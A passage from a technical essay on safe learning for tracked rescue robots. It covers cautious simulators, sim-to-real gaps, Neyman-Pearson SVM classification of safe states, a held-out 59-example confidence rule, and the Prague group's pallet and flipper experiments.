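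Suppose a puddle hides either level ground or a deep hole, with equal probability. A flipper setting has a 95% chance of being safe on level ground and a 5% chance over the hole, so S is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. In an example from the paper, the best available setting also has an S of about 0.5, which is below a limit of 0.8. The robot then stops and measures the missing heights by touch with its arm. It continues until a setting passes or no squares are left to measure. If no setting passes, it hands control of the flippers to the operator.

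The group's preferred model is a regression forest, a collection of decision trees. Each branching point in a tree checks whether one variable exceeds a threshold, such as whether the ground in a certain square is higher than 10 cm. If that height is missing, the calculation follows both branches and weights the results by how common each branch was in the training data. The group tested this by hiding more and more squares in hundreds of recorded states, starting at the front of the map. Interpolation chose an acceptable flipper setting about as often as the averaging methods when few squares were hidden, but its success rate dropped sharply as more were hidden, while theirs stayed high.

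Probing with an arm is slow, so the order of the measurements matters. The group compared random probing, a method that first measures the square with the most influence on the prediction, and a policy learned by trial and error. The learned policy combined with the regression forest worked best. The group only simulated the arm in these comparisons, by revealing heights they had hidden. *Safe Obstacle Traversal with Incomplete Data*, a thesis from the same university, reports experiments with aluminium foil in which a real arm filled in parts of the map that the laser scanner could not see.

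The group also drove the real robot for 775 metres, without using the arm, over obstacles that included stairs, rubble and forest ground. On one rubble course, an inexperienced operator took a median of 164 seconds when controlling the flippers by hand and 67 seconds when the learned model controlled them. The penalty for steep pitch and rough motion fell from 68 to 33. In the forest, an experienced operator was slightly slower with the learned model, at 74 seconds instead of 66. These drives show that the model copes with naturally incomplete maps, but not whether a setting with an S of 0.8 is safe 80% of the time.

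The cautious simulator could use the same idea by filling in the missing heights in several plausible ways, simulating each version of the ground and keeping the worst result. This is stricter than averaging. If nine out of ten equally likely versions are certainly safe and one is certainly not, S is 0.9 and the setting passes a limit of 0.8, but the worst-case label is unsafe. The method is also slow, because 20 versions of the ground and 50 sets of parameters require 1,000 runs per state, or about half an hour of computing at the speed above. A single touch with the arm might shorten this by ruling out most of the 20 versions.

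### How a dangerous state can get a safe label

A simulator whose physics leaves something out can break the caution requirement, even if it runs thousands of cases. Fast models of robot tracks generally don't include sinking into soil, as Pecka and colleagues note in their 2017 comparison. A simulated heap of rubble therefore holds the robot up when a real one may give way, and no friction coefficient can reproduce that. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the same problem for two-legged robots. Simulating soft ground realistically takes so much computing that training often uses only rigid, flat surfaces, and the resulting policies fail on carpet or grass.

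*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) concludes that a simulation can match a robot's body motion without matching its contact forces. In the experiment, a legged robot rocked its body back and forth five times a second with one foot on a plate that measured force. The researchers compared the real robot with four versions of a simulation. In all four, the error in the rocking speed was below 5% of its measured range, but the contact forces did not show the same agreement. This matters for a safety check that has to recognise hard impacts, because a simulator that reproduces the robot's path over a pallet may still underestimate how hard the robot lands. The foot stayed on the plate throughout, so the experiment didn't test impacts, which are probably harder to simulate.

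Engineers understand the robot's own motors better, since they can test them without any ground. Bjelonic and colleagues (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hung a legged robot in the air so its legs could swing freely, and compared the real joint movements with simulated ones. They used this approach on three main robots and more than ten others. Good motor models remove one source of error, but a test with hanging legs can't measure ground friction or detect loose bricks.

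Wrong parameter ranges can also make the simulator less cautious. If Θ contains only friction values from dry concrete and wood, the worst case over Θ covers only dry buildings. The workaround for grousers, a higher friction coefficient, carries a similar risk. It may describe quite well how the ridges hook over the edge of a pallet, but on a smooth, wet metal plate they have nothing to hook onto, so the simulated robot has more grip than the real one.

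The simulation may also start from the wrong state. *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, 2026), from the Prague group, describes this problem. The robot's body hides the ground underneath it, so the robot has to use earlier sensor readings and estimate how far it has moved since. This estimate drifts on steps and loose ground, where flippers are most useful, because the tracks slip and the body drops suddenly. On a pallet, Číhala and colleagues found a visible offset between the robot's map and the true surface, as well as a false spike in the map caused by a reflected laser beam.

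Drift moves the entire edge of the pallet in the map. If the real edge is 10 cm closer than the map shows, the simulated robot still has 10 cm of support that the real robot has lost. Adding a little random noise to each height doesn't cover this kind of error, because it makes the simulated ground rougher but leaves the edge where it was. The range E therefore has to include shifts of the whole map, and the designers have to know how large these can get.

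Some errors are too big for any reasonable noise range to cover. Číhala and colleagues hid a log in tall grass, where the laser scanner measured the top of the grass and missed the log. The best controller that relied on a map got stuck. Their new controller got across because it uses no map and reacts instead to the tilt of the body, the flipper angles and whether the robot is moving. A simulator does need a map, because it has to be given some ground to simulate. In a case like this, the map would probably show a gentle bump where the real robot faces a log.

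The same work gives less evidence of how accurate track simulation has become. The new controller performed about as well as the best map-based ones both in simulation and on a real pallet. But the robot drove at 0.6 m/s in simulation and, for safety, at only 0.25 m/s in reality, so comparing the two sets of runs does not directly test the simulator.

### When the simulator clears almost nothing

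Wider ranges and added margins help guard against all these problems, but each addition also makes the simulator reject some safe states. In the invented slope example, the real limit is 30°. By the tangent rule, the lowest friction coefficient in Θ determines the steepest slope the simulator can label safe. The last column subtracts 2° for errors in the measured pitch and another 2° for errors in the simulation.

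| Lowest friction coefficient in Θ | Steepest slope cleared | With both margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 25° | 21° |
| 0.30 | 17° | 13° |
| 0.10 | 6° | 2° |

With the last of these simulators, the robot could hardly leave a flat floor, and more rounds of the loop wouldn't help.

The worst-case label also doesn't depend on how likely the worst case is. Suppose a state is dangerous only if friction, load position and ground shape are all in the worst 5% of their ranges. If the three are independent, this happens once in 8,000 cases, but the simulator still labels the state unsafe. A simulator that treats every unknown separately will even reject states because of combinations that can't occur, such as dry-floor friction in a flooded room.

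Pecka and colleagues argue that caution doesn't have to be this restrictive. They report that their simulator left the robot enough freedom to find safe policies with high rewards. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pallet and a robot state with two variables. When they turned off the safety constraint, one search found policies with higher rewards than any constrained search had, and they took this as a sign that the best policies are unsafe. But the unsafe labels came from the cautious simulator, so some of those policies may have been harmless on the real robot, and only running them there could have settled it.

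A better way to shrink the false-unsafe region is to learn more about the actual ground, so that Θ can be smaller and still contain the true values. *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* warns that a precise model is very difficult or even impossible to obtain from sensors in an unknown environment, but narrowing a range is easier than finding a precise value. The arm can measure a missing height, and if the robot stands still on a slope, that gives a lower limit for the friction there. This limit holds only for the ground under the robot's tracks, since the next patch may be wet and have less friction.

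## How the SVM extends the labels

The classifier has to use the states labelled by the loop to label every other state. Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda do this with Neyman-Pearson SVMs, which build on the ordinary SVM. The ordinary SVM treats both kinds of error alike.

### The widest margin

In the pallet task, a state is a point on a chart with body pitch on one axis and terrain height on the other. The simplest classifier draws a straight line between the safe points and the unsafe ones. It does so by giving each state x a score:

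```
f(x) = w·x + b
```

Here w contains one weight per variable and b shifts the line. The classifier labels a state safe if its score is positive, so the line is where the score is zero.

If one line separates the two groups, many others do too. Some pass so close to a safe point that a tiny sensor error would change its label. An SVM chooses the line with the widest margin, which means that the nearest labelled points on either side are as far away as possible. With y = +1 for a safe label and y = −1 for an unsafe one, the problem is:

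```
minimise    ½‖w‖²
subject to  yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1   for every labelled state i
```

The constraint puts every point on its correct side of the line, with a score of at least 1 on one side and at most −1 on the other. A point's distance from the line is the size of its score divided by ‖w‖, the length of w. The gap between the two groups is therefore 2/‖w‖, so the smallest ‖w‖ gives the widest gap.

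With only one variable, the line becomes a single cut-off. Suppose the simulator labels slopes of 10° and 20° safe, and slopes of 26° and 30° unsafe. The solution is w = −1/3 and b = 23/3, which puts the cut-off at 23°, halfway between 20° and 26°. Only the examples at 20° and 26°, called the support vectors, determine the cut-off.

Now suppose the simulator also rejects one 15° slope because the height map contained a false spike. No cut-off separates the groups any more, so the problem has no solution. The usual remedy is to let each example violate its constraint by an amount ξ, called slack, and to charge for it:

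```
minimise    ½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ
subject to  yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ  and  ξᵢ ≥ 0
```

An example with a slack between 0 and 1 is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin, and one with a slack above 1 is on the wrong side. If the cut-off and weights don't change, the 15° slope scores 2.67 and needs a slack of 3.67. A large C penalizes this slack heavily, so the SVM moves the boundary to reduce it. With a small C, the SVM may leave the example on the wrong side.

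Slack allows the SVM to classify a point differently from its simulator label. The 15° label was wrong, so the SVM is right to differ from it. But the calculation would be the same if the label were correct because the simulator had accurately modelled a patch of ice on the slope, and the SVM would then be wrong.

### Curved boundaries

A straight line often can't separate safe states from unsafe ones. A robot can tip over forwards or backwards, so safe pitch angles lie between two limits, which a single cut-off on pitch can't describe. Adding the square of the pitch as a second variable solves this. For example, the score 400 − pitch² is positive exactly between −20° and 20°.

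An SVM can do this with very many added variables. In *Tuning Support Vector Machines for Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2010) describe the standard two steps: map each state x to a longer list of variables φ(x), then find the flat boundary with the widest margin there. The solution depends only on the products φ(x)·φ(x′) for pairs of states. A function that returns these products directly, called a kernel, makes it unnecessary to compute φ at all. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

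```
k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ²)

f(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b
```

The optimisation sets the weights aᵢ, which are zero except for support vectors. Each safe support vector raises the score of states near it, and each unsafe one lowers it. The width σ sets how far this influence extends. When σ is 5°, the kernel is 0.37 for two slopes 5° apart and 0.02 for two 10° apart. The kernel treats all variables alike, so a team first has to put pitch in degrees and height in centimetres on comparable scales.

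With a Gaussian kernel, the sum fades to zero far from every support vector, so the score approaches b. If b is positive, the SVM accepts these distant states, which is dangerous. A team can prevent this by accepting only states that score above a cut-off higher than b, or by rejecting all states too far from any labelled example.

### A price for each error

The SVM so far charges the same for slack on safe and unsafe examples, although only a false-safe error can break the robot. A cost-sensitive SVM sets two prices:

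```
minimise    ½‖w‖² + Cγ·Σξᵢ (safe examples) + C(1 − γ)·Σξᵢ (unsafe examples)
```

With γ at 0.1, the SVM weights slack on an unsafe example nine times as heavily as slack on a safe one, which pushes the boundary towards the safe examples. But it is hard to justify a ratio of nine rather than 90, just as it was hard to choose the penalty for a hard landing in the flipper robot's reward. The false-safe rate for a given ratio depends on the data.

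Neyman-Pearson classification lets the designer set the rate itself:

```
minimise    Pr(f accepts x as safe is false | x is truly safe)
subject to  Pr(f accepts x as safe | x is truly unsafe) ≤ α
```

The first line is the false-unsafe rate, and the second limits the false-safe rate. The idea comes from hypothesis testing, where the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best test if we know how both groups are distributed. Nobody knows the distribution of dangerous states in a collapsed building, but *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) extends the theory to cases where the learner has only samples from each group.

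The limit α applies to the share of unsafe states that the classifier accepts, which can differ greatly from the share of accepted states that are unsafe. Suppose 900 of 1,000 states are unsafe, and a classifier accepts 5% of those and 60% of the safe ones. It accepts 45 unsafe states and 60 safe ones, so 43% of the accepted states are unsafe. If only 100 of the 1,000 states were unsafe, the same classifier would accept 5 unsafe states and 540 safe ones, so less than 1% of the accepted states would be unsafe.

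### Finding the right penalties

Under suitable conditions, some value of γ gives the Neyman-Pearson solution, but the designer still has to find that value. Davenport and colleagues rewrite the cost-sensitive SVM with two settings between 0 and 1, one for each class. Each setting caps the share of that class's training examples that may have slack. Because both settings have a limited range, a program can try a grid of values. Davenport and colleagues used 50 values for each setting and 50 kernel widths, for a total of 125,000 combinations.

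For each combination, they estimated both error rates by cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth has been used for testing. They then chose the combination with the lowest estimated false-unsafe rate among those whose estimated false-safe rate was at most α.

With so many combinations of settings, some score well by luck. Davenport and colleagues measured the effect on 11 benchmark data sets, none about robots, using the larger of the two error rates as the score. The cross-validation estimate for the winning combination was always too optimistic, by 1 to 17 percentage points. Neighbouring settings on the grid should give similar classifiers, so they averaged each estimate with its neighbours, which reduced the bias on every data set. The full search took about 50 times as long as tuning an ordinary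 SVM, but searching along one setting at a time did about as well and took roughly as long as ordinary tuning.

Tuning the two penalties also worked better than the common shortcut of training an ordinary SVM and then moving its cut-off. But the Neyman-Pearson measure used in the comparison tolerates small violations of the limit α on the false-safe rate. It adds the excess over α, divided by α, to the false-unsafe rate. With α at 5%, a classifier with a true false-safe rate of 6% has 0.2 added to its score and can still beat one that stays within the limit but rejects many more safe states. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the winning classifiers stayed below α.

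Scott, in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification*, supports such tolerance because the measured rate is an estimate, so one can't simply reject every classifier that exceeds α. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a robot needs a limit that holds with a known level of confidence.

### Why a measured 5% can be 8%

Suppose a team keeps 100 unsafe examples out of training and the SVM accepts five of them as safe. The measured false-safe rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher. If it were 8%, the SVM would still have an 18% chance of accepting five or fewer of the 100.

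Moving the cut-off until the measured rate just meets the limit makes this worse. Measured rates scatter around the true rate, so the true rate will exceed the limit about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each and, for each one, chose the lowest cut-off with a measured error of at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error below 5%. Choosing the cut-off by cross-validation gave the same result.

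### The 59-example rule

Tong and colleagues solve this by choosing a stricter cut-off, based on the ranking of the held-out scores. Applied to the robot, the rule works as follows:

```
1  keep n unsafe examples out of training and train the SVM on the rest
2  score the n held-out examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest
3  find the smallest rank k for which
       Σ (n choose j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n−j)  ≤  δ      (sum over j = k, ..., n)
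4  accept a state as safe only if its score is above the k-th held-out score
```

Here δ is the highest probability the designer will accept that the true false-safe rate exceeds α. The sum is an upper bound on the probability of this happening, for any distribution of the scores.

The strictest choice is k = n, which sets the cut-off at the highest held-out score. If this cut-off breaks a 5% limit, more than 5% of all unsafe states score above it, although no held-out example does. Each example then had less than a 95% chance of scoring at or below the cut-off, so the chance that 59 independent examples all did is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With 58 examples the bound is 5.1%, so 95% confidence requires at least 59. The same calculation gave the number of clean simulator runs needed to rule out a rare failure.

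*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the highest score can't guarantee the limit, no lower one can. A team with only 40 held-out unsafe examples has to accept a higher α or less confidence. The paper gives two more minimum numbers but swaps them. The rule needs 29 examples for a 10% limit with 95% confidence, and 45 for a 5% limit with 90% confidence.

More examples allow a less strict cut-off. The table assumes a 5% limit and 95% confidence.

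| Held-out unsafe examples | How many may score above the cut-off | Measured false-safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 93 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 208 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

With 59 examples, a single unsafe state with an unusually high score can make the SVM reject most safe states. With 1,000 examples, the rule can discard the 38 highest scores, so the known-safe region can be larger. A stricter limit requires more held-out examples, at least 299 when α is 1%.

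The rule only moves the cut-off, the shortcut that did worse in the comparison by Davenport and colleagues. But it works with any classifier that produces a score, so a team can first tune the penalties to get a good score and then use the held-out examples to set the cut-off. Poor tuning would make the region smaller but would not change the confidence in the limit.

The guarantee requires independent examples from the same distribution as the states the robot will meet later. Fifty-nine perturbed copies of one visit to a pallet don't qualify, because they are so similar that the SVM will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. The held-out examples should come from many separate places. Each round of the loop also changes where the robot drives, so an old held-out set may no longer be representative.

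### When the "unsafe" labels include safe states

The rule also assumes that the held-out examples labeled unsafe really are unsafe. In this loop, most of those labels come from the cautious simulator, which rejects many safe states by design.

Let π be the fraction of simulator-rejected states that are truly safe. The SVM accepts a fraction s of all rejected states, a fraction g of the truly safe ones among them, and a fraction r of the truly unsafe ones. Then:

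```
s = π·g + (1 − π)·r

If s ≤ α, then (1 − π)·r ≤ α, because π·g cannot be negative.
Therefore     r ≤ α / (1 − π)
```

A cautious simulator rejects every truly unsafe state, so r is the actual false-safe rate. With α at 2% and π at 50%, r is at most 4%. For example, if the simulator rejects 1,000 states, 500 of them are truly safe and the SVM may accept up to 20 of the 1,000. In the worst case, all 20 are truly unsafe, which is 4% of the 500 unsafe states.

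The bound gets weaker as the share of rejected states that are safe increases. With α still at 2%, the bound is 20% if 90% of the states the simulator rejects are safe, and if 98% are, it reaches 100% and is uninformative. The bound also assumes that the simulator never clears an unsafe state. If the simulator clears 1% of unsafe states, those enter the known-safe region directly, and the bound in the example rises from 4% to about 5%.

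The same equation also limits how much the SVM can achieve, because the rule counts every correct recovery as an error, since the simulator labeled those states unsafe. π·g can't exceed α either, so g is at most α/π. With α at 2% and π at 50%, the SVM can recover at most 4% of the safe states that the simulator wrongly rejected, or 20 out of 500 in the example, even if it makes no mistakes.

In the invented slope example, the simulator accepts slopes up to 25°, while the real limit is 30°. Suppose the rejected slopes are spread evenly from 25° to 35°, so that half of them are safe. Accepting 2% of the rejected slopes moves the boundary to 25.2°. Moving it to 28° would mean accepting 30% of them, and the bound on the true false-safe rate would be 60%, even though the true rate would be zero.

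The choice of α seems to be the biggest weakness of using the SVM to extend the simulator's labels. A low α keeps the robot safe but adds almost nothing to the region, and a high α relies on the SVM to generalise correctly where it has no correct labels. The designer also has to know π, or at least an upper limit for it, and the simulator's labels alone don't provide one.

Better labels would solve both problems. The Prague method allows hand-labelled examples, so a team could draw rejected states at random, ask an expert to judge each one, and keep the unsafe ones as the held-out set. With π at 50%, getting 59 unsafe examples would take about 118 judgements, and α would then limit the true false-safe rate directly. The draw has to be random because an expert who chooses the examples may pick obvious cliffs that any classifier would reject. An expert can probably judge most states on a pallet,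 but states on loose rubble are much harder to judge.

*Novelty detection* deals with similar data, a clean class of ordinary examples and a mixed class of ordinary and unusual ones, and also turns the task into Neyman-Pearson classification. The method limits the error on the clean class, so it doesn't need π. In the robot's case, the clean class is the states that the simulator clears, so the method would limit how many safe states the SVM rejects, but the robot needs a limit on how many unsafe states the SVM accepts.

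### Learning from safe examples only

A one-class SVM avoids the mixed labels by training only on safe examples. It draws a boundary around most of them, and a setting caps the share left outside. Examples that the simulator wrongly labels unsafe can't distort the boundary because the SVM doesn't train on them.

The one-class SVM has no information about where the danger begins. If the safe examples end at 25°, it draws the same boundary whether the robot starts to slide at 26° or at 40°. The boundary may extend a little beyond the last safe example, and nothing in the training data limits the false-safe rate there. It may also exclude safe states just because they are rare.

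*Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) compares the one-class SVM with a two-class approach for finding the smallest region that contains a given share of the data. The two-class approach generates artificial points as the second class and then applies Neyman-Pearson classification. It proved more reliable than the one-class SVM. The artificial points help keep the region small, but they carry no information about danger.

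### Using the SVM score as a barrier

A robot can also use the SVM's score while driving to correct its actions before it reaches the boundary. *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach* (Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues, 2020) does this with a control barrier function h, which is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. The controller may let h fall quickly while h is large, more slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all at zero. At each moment, the controller picks the permitted action closest to the robot's planned action.

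The robot builds h from its laser scanner data. Each point where the laser hits an obstacle is an unsafe example, and a point a fixed distance back along the beam is a safe one. A Gaussian-kernel SVM separates the two groups. Its penalty for slack is infinite on unsafe examples and finite on safe ones, so it must classify every unsafe example correctly.

If the learned unsafe region covers the whole true one, and the robot's equations of motion are correct, a robot that starts in the learned safe region stays in it forever. The infinite penalty alone doesn't ensure full coverage, because it applies only to the points the laser hit. The gaps between those points must also be small enough that no part of an obstacle lies outside the learned unsafe region. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has scanned all obstacles in advance. A second version learns as the robot drives, and its guarantee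 holds only within sensor range.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested both versions in simulation, with a robot that moves in any direction exactly as commanded. In a 3.2 by 2 area with five obstacles, they compared the robot's paths with those it would take if it knew the obstacles exactly. The mismatch in distance, averaged over ten starting points, was 0.06 for the version that scanned in advance and 0.09 for the other.

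An infinite penalty makes sense here because when the laser detects a wall, a wall is nearly always there. In the Prague loop, the same penalty would prevent the SVM from ever changing a label assigned by the simulator.

### SVM training inside a neural network

*Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Toufighi, Bui and colleagues, 2024) combines an SVM's training objective with a neural network. A wheeled robot uses one camera image and its speed to predict which nearby waypoints it can drive to without a collision. The training labels come from reachability analysis, which computes the states from which some disturbance within set limits would cause a collision whatever the robot does. A waypoint is labeled unsafe if the planned path to it passes through such a state.

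The network turns the image and speed into the coefficients of a curved boundary between safe and unsafe waypoints. It learns mainly by minimising the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which equals the slack in an SVM. An operator can see the boundary drawn over the camera image.

In simulation, the network classified 85.7% of waypoints correctly. It recognised 91.2% of the unsafe ones, so its false-safe rate was 8.8%. A simpler network that labelled each waypoint separately did slightly better, with 86.0% correct and a false-safe rate of 6.2%. Both false-safe rates are far too high for a robot that could break. However, training penalised both kinds of error equally, and the network produces a score, so a team could apply the 59-example rule to that score. This would cause more false-unsafe errors. Toufighi and colleagues also ran the network on a real robot in unfamiliar rooms, but a person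 drove the robot and they reported no error rates for those runs.

### Reinforcement learning to train the SVM

In the Prague loop, the SVM helps a robot learn safely. Netter, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Robust Binary Classification and Fault Detection Using Reinforcement Learning*, instead use reinforcement learning to train an SVM. The SVM learns which inputs to a system are valid, and each label requires a simulation. To reduce total simulation time, their method adjusts the length of each simulation according to how likely the input is to be informative for the classifier. They tested it on several simulated classification problems and a model of a quadrotor.

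This could help the Prague loop, which needs many simulated runs. A state deep inside the known-safe region hardly affects the boundary, so a long simulation of it is mostly wasted, though a shorter run can miss damage that comes later. Netter and colleagues also use the trained system to predict whether an input is likely to violate a constraint and, if so, to adjust the input.

### When a kernel SVM still makes sense

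Much of this work now uses neural networks. In *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024), for example, a robot arm that touches and pushes objects uses a pre-trained network, called a safety critic, to estimate the risk of each action before carrying it out. A second network provides a recovery policy.

A kernel SVM remains a sensible choice if the state has few variables and labels are hard to obtain. The pallet task, with two variables and about 2,000 simulated rollouts, fits this description well. For fixed settings, SVM training is a convex problem, so it can't end at an inferior local solution, and retraining on the same labels gives the same classifier. Retraining a neural network from a different random start can move the boundary even if no label has changed. An engineer can also find the support vectors that contributed most to an SVM's score for a given state and check whether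 any of them is mislabeled.

These advantages shrink as the data grow. A kernel SVM compares training examples in pairs, so 2,000 examples produce a matrix of 4 million entries. The 175,000 examples that Toufighi and colleagues used would produce about 31 billion entries, which take up 245 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Good software doesn't store the whole matrix at once, but training still becomes slow.

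Images and large height maps cause a different problem, because the Gaussian kernel measures similarity by the distance between states. If a pallet's edge moves by one 10 cm square in the flipper robot's 100-height map, only a few heights change, so the two maps count as similar even though the robot may tip in one and not in the other. Small differences in many unimportant heights can also add up to a large distance. A neural network can learn which differences matter if it has enough examples. The Prague group used a regression forest rather than a kernel SVM for that map.

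## Tests on robots and learning from real outcomes

The Prague group's 2016 pallet experiment, a follow-up to its 2015 method, used no SVM. Pecka and colleagues ran each whole policy in the cautious simulator, which gave the resulting rollout a single label. The robot then ran only the policies labelled safe. Without a classifier, the method can't recover safe policies that the simulator wrongly rejects, but it also avoids the false-safe errors that a classifier could add.

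### Searching for a policy under a safety constraint

A policy in this experiment consists of six numbers. The angle of the front flippers is a weighted sum of body pitch and terrain height, plus a constant. The two weights and the constant make up three of the numbers, and the other three are for the rear flippers.

The search method, constrained relative entropy policy search, keeps a probability distribution over these six numbers. It draws a batch of policies from the distribution, simulates each one and shifts the distribution towards the policies that did well. If q is the old distribution and p the new one, each update solves this problem:

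```
maximise    the average reward of policies drawn from p
subject to  Σ p(ω)·log(p(ω)/q(ω)) ≤ ε
            the average safety of policies drawn from p ≥ 0.8
```

Here ω stands for the six numbers. The sum in the second line is the relative entropy, which measures how far p has moved from q and is zero if they are the same. Limiting it stops one lucky batch from moving the search too far. Safety is 1 for a safe rollout and 0 for an unsafe one, so an average of 0.8 means that four out of five policies are safe. Pecka and colleagues clearly intend 0.8 as a minimum safety level, although their printed formula would make it the maximum share of unsafe policies.

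The solution gives each simulated policy a weight:

```
weight ∝ exp((R − γ·(1 − S)) / η)
```

R is the policy's reward and S is its safety, so an unsafe policy receives a penalty of γ. η sets how much more weight the best policies get. If γ is 0.2 and η is 0.1, a safe policy with a reward of 0.7 gets 2.7 times the weight of an unsafe one with a reward of 0.8. These weights determine the next distribution.

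The designer chooses the share of policies that should be safe, and the algorithm calculates a suitable γ at every update, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for hard landings by hand.

However, the constraint covers only average safety. Pecka and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy problem with one parameter. The reward is highest at 0, but only values above 0.5 are safe. Their starting distribution puts about 36% of its policies in the safe range. With the minimum average safety set to 0.6, the solution reached 0.606. It met the constraint, but about 39% of the policies it would produce were unsafe, so a robot that ran them without a further check would soon run an unsafe one.

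### The pallet trials

Pecka and colleagues ran eight searches in the simulator, six with the safety constraint and two without. Each search took 10 to 30 updates, with about 150 simulated rollouts per update. They estimated that learning the task takes about 2,000 rollouts.

Average safety was below 0.8 most of the time. The searches raised the reward during roughly the first ten updates, then held it steady while trying to satisfy the constraint. Pecka and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the complicated shape of the set of safe policies. Most searches used a Gaussian distribution, which forms a single cloud in the space of policies. If the safe policies form two separate groups, a cloud wide enough to cover both also covers any unsafe policies between them. Searches that drew from the weighted policies without fitting a Gaussian tended to reach higher safety. In the two searches without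 the constraint, average safety fell almost to zero because the robot crossed faster but hit the ground too hard.

Before each real run, the team drew a policy and tested it in the simulator. If it failed, they drew another, so missing the threshold did not send policies labelled unsafe to the robot. It only added a few simulations, since finding ten acceptable policies takes about 17 draws at an average safety of 0.6, compared with 12 or 13 at 0.8. The check on each policy protected the robot, but its reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy.

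The team continued one of the best searches with two more updates, each using ten runs on the real robot. The mean reward was 0.80 ± 0.01 in simulation, 0.73 ± 0.10 in the first ten real runs and 0.85 ± 0.05 in the second ten. If the ranges are standard deviations, the improvement between the two real batches is unlikely to be due to chance. The team did not reuse simulated rewards in these updates, because simulator errors could have biased them.

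They also compared the new controller with an earlier flipper controller that had learned from a large hand-labelled dataset. Over ten runs with each, the pitch angles were about the same, and the new controller's accelerations were no more dangerous.

Twenty real runs are enough to compare rewards, but they are weak evidence of safety. Pecka and colleagues describe the learning process as safe but do not report how many hard landings or other failures the robot had. Even if it had none, a policy mix that fails in 14% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, or about two and a half hours of driving at 30 seconds per run. The result would apply only to similar policies on a similar pallet.

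### What one real run teaches

A run that the robot survives shows that one policy crossed one piece of ground once. If the robot breaks, the team learns that the simulator can wrongly classify a run as safe.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 95% chance that a policy the simulator cleared never fails, and a 5% chance that the simulator was wrong and the policy fails in one run out of five. One clean run lowers the chance that the simulator was wrong to 4%, and ten lower it to 0.6%, while a single crash raises it to 100%.

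The team can't tell from a crash alone which assumption was wrong. The floor may have been more slippery than in any of the simulations, or the map may have put the edge of the pallet in the wrong place. Other safe labels that depend on the same assumption are also doubtful, so the team should stop, find the cause and relabel everything.

The 2016 method replaces simulated rewards with real ones but doesn't update the safety labels. If a policy lands hard on the real robot but still travels far, it gets a high reward, and the next update favours it. The safety penalty can't counteract this, because every policy run on the robot has a safe label and so receives no penalty. Real runs also can't correct the labels of safe policies wrongly marked unsafe, because the robot never runs a rejected policy.

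The method would learn much more from a run without damage if it recorded how close the robot came to its limit, instead of only a yes-or-no label. Suppose the robot can withstand a deceleration of 20 m/s², and the simulator predicts an impact of 12 m/s² but the robot measures 17 m/s². Another policy with a predicted impact of 16 m/s² now looks dangerous, because the same 5 m/s² error would put it at 21 m/s².

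### Correcting what the simulated robot sees

By 2018, the Prague group was using real data to correct part of the simulation, but still not the safety labels. In *Data-driven Policy Transfer with Imprecise Perception Simulation*, a planner searched the simulator for flipper movements that took the robot over random obstacles while keeping tilt, acceleration and contact with fragile parts within limits. A neural network then learned to imitate these plans.

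The simulated height maps had no noise or missing squares, so a network trained on them performed poorly on real maps. The group therefore trained a second network to make simulated maps look real, using a third network that learned to distinguish the altered maps from real ones as its opponent. The group then retrained the policy on the altered maps, used it to guide the planner and repeated the process.

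In each test on the robot, it drove over a pallet ten times and over a staircase three times, which took about five minutes. A person followed the robot to prevent the worst accidents. The group gave 1 point for a good result, half a point for minor problems and none for a failure. They averaged the scores for each of eight terrain types and added the averages, so the maximum total was 8. The real tests began in round 4, once the policy worked well in simulation.

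| Round | Pallet | Climbing the stairs | Total out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 4.99 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 5.31 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.93 |

The more realistic maps probably explain part of this improvement. But the planner also used finer timing from round 6 on, so the experiment doesn't show how much the maps contributed.

A failure could mean that the robot got stuck or that it did something unsafe, so these scores don't give a rate of unsafe behaviour. They do show that a plan's safety in simulation doesn't guarantee success on the real robot. Every plan the network imitated had stayed within the simulated safety limits, but the final policy averaged only 0.60 on the real pallet. The network copied the plans imperfectly, and the simulator was designed to be realistic rather than cautious. The person walking behind the robot did the job that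 the simulator's check had done in 2016. None of the failures led to changes in the simulator's physics or safety limits.

### Correcting the safety predictions

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) uses real trials to update its safety predictions. It starts in a simulator, where it builds a large collection of policies with different outcomes. In the main example, a robot arm hits a hockey puck, and the outcome is where the puck stops. The method divides the table into cells and looks for the safest policy for each cell. It simulates each candidate policy under several conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and keeps the worst safety score. The score is the puck's smallest distance from the edge of the table.

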